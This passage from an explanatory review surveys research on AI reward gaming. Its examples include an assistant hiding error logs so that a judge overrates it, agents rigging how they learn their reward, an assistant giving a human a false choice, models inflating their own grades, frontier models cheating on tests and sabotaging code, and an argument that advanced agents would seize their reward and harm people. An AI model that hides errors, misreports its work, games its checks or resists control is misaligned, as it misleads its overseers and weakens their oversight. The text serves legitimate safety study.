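- *Deceptive inflation*: the agent's policy looks better than the best one, and the judge overestimates it more on average.
- *Overjustification*: the judge underestimates the agent's policy less on average, but its true reward is lower.

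Lang and colleagues prove that the agent must show at least one of these failures if no policy both looks best and is truly best, and if each state always looks the same to the judge. The definitions cover only the judge's errors and the resulting loss, so an agent can meet them without intending to deceive.

In their main example, an assistant installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run on the graphics card. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, in which case a failure subtracts 6 instead of 5. The judge reads only the log, which looks the same after a hidden failure as it would if the assistant had stopped after installing the driver.

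In one situation, the installation works half the time, and a judge who sees a silent log thinks there is a 50% chance that the installation failed. In another, the installation works one time in ten, and she thinks the chance is 90%.

| After installing the driver | True reward, 50% case | Apparent reward, 50% case | True reward, 10% case | Apparent reward, 10% case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
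| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

*Averages worked out from the rewards in the example by Lang and colleagues. The column headings give the chance that the installation works.*

In the 50% case, the assistant learns to hide errors, which is called deceptive inflation. A visible failure is worth −4, but a silent log looks worth −2 to the judge, because she thinks the assistant may have stopped. The assistant keeps hiding errors until her suspicion passes 5/6, or about 83%.

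More suspicion isn't always better, though. In the 10% case, the assistant should stop after the driver, but the judge would probably read the silent log as a hidden failure. Because a visible failure looks better to her than silence, the assistant attempts an installation that fails nine times out of ten. This behaviour, called overjustification, gets it −2.5 instead of 1.

### Recovering the true reward from a judge with a poor view

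These failures come partly from the designer's false assumption that the judge sees everything. If the designer instead knows exactly what the judge believes when she reads each log, the designer can learn from her comparisons, up to a constant, the average value she places on what may have happened given that log. The designer then has to work backwards from those averages to the value of what did happen.

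This is possible in another of the paper's examples, where the assistant installs Python and can then add NumPy, a mathematics package. Installing NumPy successfully leaves the same log as stopping after Python. Suppose the judge considers these two outcomes equally likely and values that log at 3.5. Other logs, such as those with visible failures, show that stopping is worth 1. Installing NumPy successfully must then be worth 6, since the average of 6 and 1 is 3.5.

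The same method fails for CUDA. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, and no other log separates the two cases. If the judge considers the cases equally likely and values the log at 11, success could be worth 11 in both. But her answers would be the same if success were worth −89 with errors shown and 111 with errors hidden, since those values also average 11. An agent that settled on those values would hide errors, even with a perfect model of what she believes.

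Lang and colleagues prove that, in general, the comparisons determine every run's total reward, up to a constant, exactly when any change to the rewards that alters a run's total also alters at least one of the judge's averages. When this holds, small mistakes about her beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred rewards.

The researchers tested four versions of the two examples with a simulated judge whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary training failed to find the best policy in all four, while training that took the judge's beliefs into account found it in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the comparisons weren't enough to determine the rewards. A real designer would have to find out what each judge believes, and people don't form detailed beliefs about everything that could have produced a log. The paper suggests modelling only what judges expect about the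 features they care about.

### Learning processes an agent can rig

The installer gains by changing how its work looks. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) show in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that an agent that keeps learning its reward while it acts could instead steer which reward it learns.

Their example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 under the banker reward, and success as a doctor is worth only 1 under the doctor reward. The child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". Asking the mother also has a penalty of 1, whichever reward turns out to be right. The child still asks her, because

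asking the mother: 10 − 1 = 9

asking the father: 1.

The agent accepts a guaranteed loss under both rewards so that it will be judged by the easier one. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the reward it expects to learn, averaged over the possible outcomes. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss.

They also trained a simulated agent on a small grid with a pile of money for the banker, a stethoscope for the doctor, and a penalty of 0.1 per move. Until the agent asks a parent, it uses the average of the two rewards. In one version, the agent has learned that both parents would say "doctor". It takes the money without asking, because its averaged reward gives it 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Asking would have replaced that average with the doctor reward, under which taking the money scores −0.1 and going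 straight to the stethoscope scores 0.9.

An agent can still exploit a learning process that is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and it should try to win with whichever colour it gets. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded for a black win if it plays white, and for a white win if it plays black. Each reward still has a 50% chance of being the one it ends up with, so the swap doesn't rig the process. But the agent will choose to swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

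A stronger condition rules this out. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward depends only on facts that the agent's actions can't change, and the agent's experience only gives it evidence about those facts. For example, if the parents always agree, asking either one reveals which career is right. With an uninfluenceable process, the chess player would account for having swapped the labels and read them in reverse.

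### Why an honest Bayesian can't expect to change its mind

A value learner with a fixed prior and a correct likelihood has this protection. Let θ be what the human values, as before, and let e be the evidence the agent might receive under some policy. By Bayes' rule,

P(e | policy) × P(θ | e, policy) = P(θ) × P(e | θ, policy).

Adding up both sides over every possible e gives

expected later belief in θ = P(θ),

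because the probabilities of all the possible pieces of evidence add up to 1. The policy has dropped out of the right-hand side. The agent can choose how much it learns, but it can't expect to push its belief in a direction it prefers.

The earlier garden figures fit this. When the robot watches its owner choose between watering and the bucket, W, the hypothesis that she values watered plants, has a 46% chance of rising from 50% to 95% and a 54% chance of falling to 11%. The average is

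0.46 × 0.95 + 0.54 × 0.11 ≈ 0.50,

which is where it started. Now suppose it locks the tap first, so that she can only use the bucket. A robot that takes the lock into account learns nothing from what she does, so W stays at 50%.

The child had no such protection because it adopted whatever the first parent said, rather than treating the answer as evidence about a career that was already right or wrong. Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can become uninfluenceable if the agent asks what it *would* have learned under a fixed policy, the hypothetical-past design described earlier. They compare this to maximising the reward somebody would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but that note isn't evidence of what the person would have written.

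The protection makes the agent harder to correct, because if people can modify the learning process while the agent is running, the agent can almost certainly rig it. Designers therefore have to decide many things in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

### When the likelihood leaves out tampering

The guarantee also depends on the likelihood, which the designer has to supply. Everitt and colleagues point out that the usual choice, a Boltzmann model of the user, doesn't describe data the agent has tampered with.

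Suppose the gardener locks the tap but keeps using the ordinary Boltzmann formula, which assumes that the owner could have watered the plants. When she takes the bucket, the gardener lowers W to 11%, as if she had chosen freely. It then values the bucket at about 5.4, although a robot that accounted for the lock would still value it at 3.5.

Whether the gardener has a motive to lock the tap depends on how it predicts her behaviour. If it predicts her with the same formula it uses to learn from her, it expects the lock to make no difference, so it has no motive. It can still mislead itself by accident, for example if it locks the tap to save water. The danger is greater if it has learned from experience that people with locked taps use the bucket, but its learning rule still treats each use as a free choice. It can then predict that it will value the bucket at 5.4 if it locks the tap, compared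 with 4.3 if it watches her choose freely. If it plans by the reward it will end up with, it will therefore lock the tap.

Everitt and Hutter's chess program had the same mismatch between what it predicted and how it learned. The formula for expected belief still holds within the learning rule's model, but that model no longer matches what the robot correctly predicts will happen. Observing the owner for longer won't automatically fix the rule, because the owner's behaviour never shows the robot the intended reward.

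A wrong likelihood can also make the agent disregard good evidence. If it assumes that people who shout are usually joking, it will learn nothing when its owner shouts at it to take the bucket off, so her correction will have no effect.

### When the agent wants to know too much

Even a correct likelihood leaves the agent with a reason to seek information, which Claim 4 explicitly allows. For the gardener, knowing for certain whether W or L is true would be worth

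0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.5,

compared with 4.3 for watching its owner once. If it could force the truth out of her, it would do so whenever the harm to her counted for less than about 0.2. The limit would be about 19 if it needed the answer for 100 days and could otherwise watch her only once, because the benefit would grow each day while the harm would happen once.

The robot also has to know that coercion is harmful. Neither W nor L includes a penalty for frightening the owner, so a robot with only these two hypotheses would treat interrogation as harmless. As Everitt and colleagues point out, uninfluenceable learning stops an agent from choosing which answer it gets, but not from using undesirable means to get the answer sooner.

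### An assistant that hides things for the human's benefit

In the cases so far, the agent interfered with evidence because its reward or learning rule was wrong. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether an ideal assistant, which shares the human's reward and acts as well as possible, would ever interfere with evidence. They study assistance games in which each player may see only part of the world.

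An action *interferes with observations* if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would have given the human more information. One signal gives more information than another if somebody who had only the first could produce the second from it, perhaps by adding random noise, but not the other way round. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still work out accurate probabilities, although she is less certain.

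In a simple case, the ideal assistant makes errors visible, unlike the installer that hid them. It is installing CUDA on a remote machine, and can switch on logging first. The installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only when CUDA works and gets 0.5 on average, so the assistant switches on logging. In general, an ideal assistant that sees nothing the human can't see never needs to interfere with her evidence, as long as she also acts optimally.

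An assistant with private information can have a good reason to hide options from the human. Suppose she asks for a list of CUDA versions. Four are available, but only one works with her other software, and only the assistant knows which. If she sees all four and picks at random, she has a 25% chance of success. If the assistant removes the three that don't work, she is certain to succeed. Removing a version counts as interference if we consider that action alone. But if she knows that the assistant removes only versions that won't work, she learns more from the short list than from the full one. The paper proves that interference is never necessary for the best result when we judge the whole policy in this way.

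This kind of filtering helps her, but the assistant could avoid it by telling her which version to install. If it can send messages freely and she understands them, it never needs to interfere. In practice, messages take time to read and people misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect the incentive to interfere to remain.

In a more troubling case, the assistant can give the human a false choice. She is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer has a graphics processor or an ordinary one, and a little about who made the processor. Both computers have ordinary processors, so her choice will reveal only which manufacturer she prefers. The assistant, which will later have to choose a computer for her, can make one look as if it has a graphics processor to find out which type she prefers.

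Suppose getting her preferred type is worth 10 to her and getting her preferred manufacturer is worth 1. If the assistant is honest, she gets 1 now and an average of 5 later, because it has to guess which type she prefers. If it shows her the false choice, she gets an average of 0.5 now and 10 later. She gains overall, but only because the assistant has misled her about what she was choosing. The incentive to mislead her disappears if the two can communicate freely in both directions. Emmons and colleagues reply that asking before every decision would be a nuisance. That is a fair objection when there are hundreds of small preferences, but here one question would be enough.

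The assistant may also hide information because the human makes mistakes. She has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual tells her which is better and by how much, while a summary tells her only which is better. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model gives

summary: 4 × 0.982 ≈ 3.93

full manual: 0.5 × (1 × 0.731) + 0.5 × (7 × 0.999) ≈ 3.86.

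The summary does slightly better because, in this model, people make more mistakes when they know that little is at stake. The paper's informal explanation is that a long manual is easier to misread, but the formula doesn't include length. A reader who always picked the better setting would get 4 from either document, so the assistant would have no reason to withhold the manual. The Boltzmann-like model fit real Minecraft players poorly, so an advantage of 0.07 is a weak reason to hide anything from a real person.

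Emmons and colleagues also measured the trade-off in a simulated shop with five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers, one that only the shopper sees and one that the assistant may see. The assistant can hide products, which steers her away from bad ones but prevents her from using what she knows about them. When the assistant had no private information, each extra product it hid made the result worse. The more it knew, the more it gained from hiding products, up to a point.

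When the simulated shopper chose almost at random (β = 0.01), the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which made the choice for her, even though it knew less than she did. The shopper benefited because the assistant was right about how badly she chose. An assistant that mistook a competent shopper for a random one would have the same reason to hide four products, and would discard her better information. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when they have interfered with what users see, and let users override it.

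## Do trained agents act on the incentive?

The garden's bucket is worth about 54 points of observed reward even if no agent ever goes there, so its value doesn't show that a system trained on this reward will seek out the bucket.

A trained gardener that heads for the alcove may be trying to raise its reward, or it may have a habit of walking to the top right corner, which training strengthened because the reward there was high. A designer could find out which by moving the bucket. A gardener with the habit would still walk to the old corner, while one that sought reward would look for the bucket in its new place. The difference matters because fixing the one fault makes the habit harmless, but an agent that seeks reward will look for another.

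### An argument that advanced agents would interfere

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would act on the incentive. Suppose people send the agent a large reward when something about the world pleases them, and leave it to work out what. The agent may conclude that wet plants please them. It may also conclude that the sending of the reward itself pleases them, and no observation can refute this second conclusion.

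The agent can test the second idea by entering the bucket once. Say that it earns 0.76 per step by watering. If only wet plants count, it expects 0 for a step in the bucket, and if only the signal counts, it expects 1 per step from then on. It gives the second possibility a chance of just 1%. With n steps left, trying the bucket is worth

0.01 × 0.24 × n − 0.99 × 0.76,

which is above zero once n passes about 313. When the agent tries it, the reward it receives is 1, because its reward really does come from the signal. It then has no reason to leave.

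In outline, the argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does, including hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It understands what it could gain or lose by learning more, and acts accordingly.
3. It doesn't start with a strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
4. Testing the difference costs it little.
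5. An agent with enough possible actions can probably find a way to interfere, unless some theoretical argument rules it out.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents, such as the people trying to stop it.

In a companion essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen says the six assumptions imply that such an agent would cause everyone to die, because people would be a threat to it once it had the maximum reward.

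Gaming doesn't require these assumptions, which describe an agent that games its reward on purpose. A2C and Rainbow, the algorithms in the 2017 garden, formed no hypotheses and still ended up in the bucket. An agent that games its reward on purpose must also plan far ahead. One that looked only 100 steps ahead would find the test above not worth making, and short-sightedness is one of the remedies that Cohen and colleagues discuss. They also consider imitation, quantilisation, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning, and have concerns about all of them.

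The six assumptions leave one thing unargued, which is that training produces an agent that plans to get reward in the first place.

### What reward does during training

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that trained agents generally don't act on the incentive. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. He thinks most trained agents won't be reward optimizers, because reward changes an agent during training but need not be the agent's goal.

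Policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, show what he means. In a simple version, after each action

change in the preference for that action = learning rate × (reward − usual reward) × (1 − probability of that action).

The reward sets the size of the adjustment. The adjustment makes the agent more likely to repeat what it just did, but doesn't make it think about reward. It also doesn't encourage an action that the agent never tries. If a gardener has a 1-in-10,000 chance of wandering into the alcove in each episode and trains for 1,000 episodes, there is a 90% chance that it never goes there, in which case the reward in the alcove makes no difference, however large it is.

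In Turner's example, a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led the robot to do this, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand the button and could press it itself, but nothing in its training has rewarded it for thinking about the button. It also has a reason not to press it, since doing so would train it to press buttons instead of tidying up.

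One objection is that some learning algorithms are proven to find the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that the proofs require the agent to try everything, and that by the same reasoning people would be bound to become drug addicts. Another objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. It does, but it selects just as strongly for agents that pursue anything that always comes with reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, agents that pursue red objects do as well as agents that pursue reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim.

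This is a good reply to the claim that reinforcement learning produces reward seekers by definition. It is less reassuring about the garden. A2C is a policy-gradient method, and it found the bucket because it moved at random in a tiny world. For such cases, Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand what pressing it would do.

Turner limits the essay to policy-gradient agents that don't plan with a model of the world. An agent that picks the plan with the highest predicted reward is searching for reward by design, and Turner accepts that an idealised version would take control of its reward. He doubts that real systems resemble it. The question is still open. An online post, *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would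 settle how broad.

### What counts as seeking reward

Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed language models. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then, because a language model has read about reward, and about machines that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. Training can therefore strengthen thoughts about reward that the model already has, whereas a robot trained from scratch learns about rubbish long before it could learn about reward. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce reward-seeking spontaneously.

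The essay separates two things that people call reward hacking. One is finding an unintended solution, as when a model writes the expected answers into its code so that the code passes the tests without solving the problem. The other is optimizing for the reward itself, as when a model overwrites its reward with the largest possible number. Turner says nearly all observed cases are of the first kind. His main evidence is Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which tried to lead a Claude model step by step towards editing its own reward function. By his count, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

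Some of his readers find the line less clear. One argues that OpenAI's o3 seems to want to "solve the task", and that its idea of the task can include tampering with the code that tests it. That goal is closer to the reward than to what the user wanted, though it is not a wish for a number. Another brings up a model that was supposed to make a program run faster and instead changed the timer to report zero. Like the gardener's camera, the timer supplies information that something else uses to compute the reward, so changing it is input tampering. A model could do that without any interest in the reward itself.

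Another reader asks why the distinction matters, since a system in use usually has no reward to overwrite. *Two notions of a goal* explains that an agent whose training has ended only chooses actions and no longer learns from their results. Turner's readers conclude that the distinction matters because future systems may keep learning while people use them, and would then have a reward they could overwrite.

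Turner proposes a test that could prove him wrong. Someone would have to show a system that, after ordinary training and across many kinds of task, chooses reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward more than 70% of the time. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, so a high score from gaming wouldn't be enough.

### Language models in the garden

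Çağatan and Zhao, who turned DeepMind's gridworlds into text, put four language models into them without any extra training. Each model played 100 episodes of at most 50 steps in each world. These are the average rewards in the two worlds described earlier:

| Model | Garden, observed | Garden, true | Boat race, observed | Boat race, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 | −18.98 | −14.00 |
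| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 | −19.94 | −9.06 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 | 24.07 | 48.42 |

*Results from Çağatan and Zhao.*

With the settings in DeepMind's code, each step in the bucket adds roughly 0.5 to the gap between the two garden rewards. By that estimate, GPT-5-mini spent about 20 of the 50 steps in the bucket, GPT-4.1-mini about 14 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking about 8. Qwen3-235B-Instruct has no gap, so it apparently never went in. An agent that stands still for all 50 steps gets a true reward of about 3, because some plants start out wet. The three models that used the bucket got little more than that.

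Çağatan and Zhao conclude that these models game the reward without training. The models did spend time in the bucket, but the set-up makes it hard to say why. To avoid giving the answer away, the researchers told each model only that it was the letter A in a grid and could move in four directions. The prompt contained the current grid and the model's last few observations and moves. It didn't mention watering or include the reward. The program calculated the "observed reward" but never showed it to the models, so they can't have been responding to it.

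A model with no stated goal may walk to the symbol that looks most like a destination. In another of the worlds, where a tile marked "I" can switch the agent off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking mistook the tile for something to collect and walked into it. It got a high true reward for not resisting the off switch, which Çağatan and Zhao rightly call an accident. The same kind of accident could explain the time in the bucket.

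Results from the absent-supervisor world also suggest that the models weren't gaming the reward deliberately. The forbidden shortcut in that world carries a penalty only when the supervisor is present, so an agent that wanted reward and understood the rules would take the long way round under supervision. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 in observed reward and 13.39 in true reward, but this gap doesn't show that it chose to cheat when the supervisor was absent.

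In the boat race, every model's true reward was higher than its observed reward. Moving back and forth on one arrow for 50 steps earns about 25 in observed reward and nothing in true reward, while sailing laps earns about 25 in observed reward and 50 in true reward. By these figures, Qwen3-235B-Thinking was racing almost perfectly. In one episode the researchers examined, GPT-5-mini got stuck between two cells and carried on after noting that it was going back and forth. However, its average scores are well below what an agent that exploited the observed reward competently would earn.

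Qwen3-235B-Instruct had an observed reward of −19.94, so it wasn't exploiting anything, though the researchers also describe its result as a clear exploit. When they told it to complete laps, its true reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96 and its observed reward rose to 6.82, so part of its trouble was that it didn't know what to do. It still did much worse than Qwen3-235B-Thinking did without that instruction, which suggests that the two models also differ in ability.

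### Training on the observed reward

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. They measured the same models before and after training, which makes this a better test of its effect. They used four worlds, including the boat race and the absent supervisor but not the tomato garden, so this work doesn't show whether training would lead a language model to go to the bucket.

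Before training, every model scored below −20 on both rewards in the boat race. After training, the 7-billion and 14-billion models reached about 22 in observed reward, close to the 25 available, but ended near 0 in true reward. They had learned to rock back and forth, as A2C and Rainbow had in 2017. This is clear evidence that training produced gaming.

It is weak evidence of a wish for reward, though, because an agent that cared only about the reward would have no preference between rocking and laps. The training method runs the model four times from the same start and strengthens the behaviour in the runs that did better than average. The models found the two-cell loop at once and never completed a lap in training, so the loop was the only successful behaviour that training could strengthen. Turner would expect a habit to form this way.

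The researchers blame the gaming on too little exploration. They tried prompts that encouraged the model to explore, a longer memory of past moves, step-by-step credit for good actions and a bonus for varied output, but none prevented it. In the boat race, more exploration might not have been enough, because a model that discovered the lap would have earned no more reward for it than for gaming.

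In the world with the absent supervisor, training raised the 14-billion-parameter model's observed reward from −62.5 to about 40 and its true reward from −62.5 to about 25, although the researchers had to stop the training early. Because true reward rose a great deal, this result is milder than the one in the paper's summary, where training fails to improve true reward and can make it worse.

In a third world, there was no gap between the rewards, but most of the models still learned something useless. They had to cross an island to a goal without stepping into the water. Entering the water ends the episode and each step loses a point, so drowning quickly loses fewer points than walking aimlessly for a long time. The smaller models learned to head for the water, apparently because they failed to distinguish it from the goal. This behaviour is not evidence of a desire to drown, which is a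 reason to be cautious about reading a motive into the boat race.

### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave models a much easier way to raise their reward. They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. There were three versions of the training:

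- In the *control* version, the reward was an external score for the answer.
- In the *honest* version, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the reward was still the external score.
- In the *self-grade* version, the model's own grade was the reward.

The honest and self-grade versions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from whether the model was rewarded for its grade. In the self-grade version, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed at about 0.05, compared with 0.20 in the control version. Its grades were too high by 0.92 on average, compared with about 0.55 in the honest version, so rewarding the model for its grade accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation.

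The remaining 0.55 may reflect the scale more than the model. The external score for a summary measures how many words it shares with a reference summary, and even the control model only reached 0.20, so a model that gave a decent summary 0.75 would look badly overconfident. In the honest version, inflation was close to zero or negative for arithmetic and film reviews, where an answer is plainly right or wrong.

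Africa and Ting prove that inflating the grade is the best policy under the self-grade reward. If honest work can earn at most r per step and a false report always earns 1, a false report gains at least 1 − r each time. This proof is about the incentive, but the update rule alone is enough to explain what the models did. Suppose a model's rewards have averaged 0.6. A grade of 1 is then 0.4 above average and becomes more likely, while a grade of 0.5 is 0.1 below average and becomes less likely. After enough rounds, the model always writes 1, whether or not it has learned that its grade is its reward.

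This makes the study good evidence that a designer shouldn't let a model's own grade decide its reward, but it is weak evidence about the models' motives. The models could also cheat without giving up the task. Mistral kept an accuracy of about 0.75 in arithmetic while it inflated its grades. Africa and Ting tested only two small models, each trained for 500 rounds. They warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when the reward doesn't depend on them, for instance because it expects good grades to affect whether people use it.

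### Inferring what a trained model pursues

If inverse reinforcement learning can estimate what a person wants from her behaviour, it might also estimate what a trained model is pursuing. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare a language model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Under the usual formula for that training, with the penalty for moving away from the original model set to 1,

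reward of an answer = log(probability after training / probability before) + a constant for each question.

Suppose training raises the probability of a long answer from 10% to 40% and lowers that of a short one from 40% to 20%. The long answer's reward must then be log 4 − log 0.5 ≈ 2.08 higher than the short one's. For real answers, the constant takes too much computation to find. Beigi and colleagues avoid computing it by training a network to pick out the trained model's answer from among four answers by the original model. The score the network learns to give an answer is the estimated reward.

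They tested this on models they had trained with five known reward models. The estimated and actual rewards ranked answers similarly, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but its results table shows it as the maximum.) A new model trained on the estimated reward was hard to tell from the one it imitated. When GPT-4 compared their answers, it preferred the new model's 46% to 49% of the time.

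A second network then splits the estimated reward into thousands of parts, each responding to some pattern in the text. The researchers collect 100 to 500 answers known to be gamed and look for parts that are unusually active on them. In a model that had learned to write too much, they found 22 such parts, which responded to padding, repetition and needless caveats. In a model that refused too often, penalising the suspect parts cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2% and made the model slightly better at refusing harmful ones.

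That is a useful diagnosis of behaviour, but it is limited as evidence of motive because many rewards fit the same behaviour, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same limitation when applied to people. Suppose the reward model always gave longer answers higher scores. A language model whose goal was length and one whose goal was a high score would have written the same answers, and the method would estimate the same reward for both. The robot had the same problem with W and L when the garden had no bucket. The two models would behave differently only in a situation where longer answers did not score higher, and the method uses no answers from such a situation.

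The test conditions were also favourable, because the researchers trained their models with the same procedure that the formula describes. The diagnosis starts from known examples of gaming, so it can't reveal a kind that nobody has noticed.

### Cheating in frontier models

The most capable systems cheat often enough to distort measurements of their ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR doesn't consider either figure robust, but a few odd runs can't explain a gap this wide.

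The figures show how much the score depends on cheating, but not why the model cheated. It may have cheated in order to pass the test, or it may equally have been following a habit of getting checks to pass, learned from training on thousands of coding problems where that was the most reliable way to get a reward. To tell which, someone would have to give the model tasks where it could cheat but no check would register the result, and see whether it still cheated.

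A 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gives some evidence of what a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a language model information about ways to game coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where those tricks worked. The model learned to use the tricks, and it also began to behave badly in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code. A habit of fooling tests wouldn't by itself lead to sabotage, nor would a desire for reward alone, because the sabotage earned none.

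When the researchers told the model during training that gaming the tasks was acceptable, it still learned to game them, but the other bad behaviour largely disappeared. The tricks worked as well as before, so the incentive was the same. Changing how the instructions described the behaviour changed what kind of agent the training produced.
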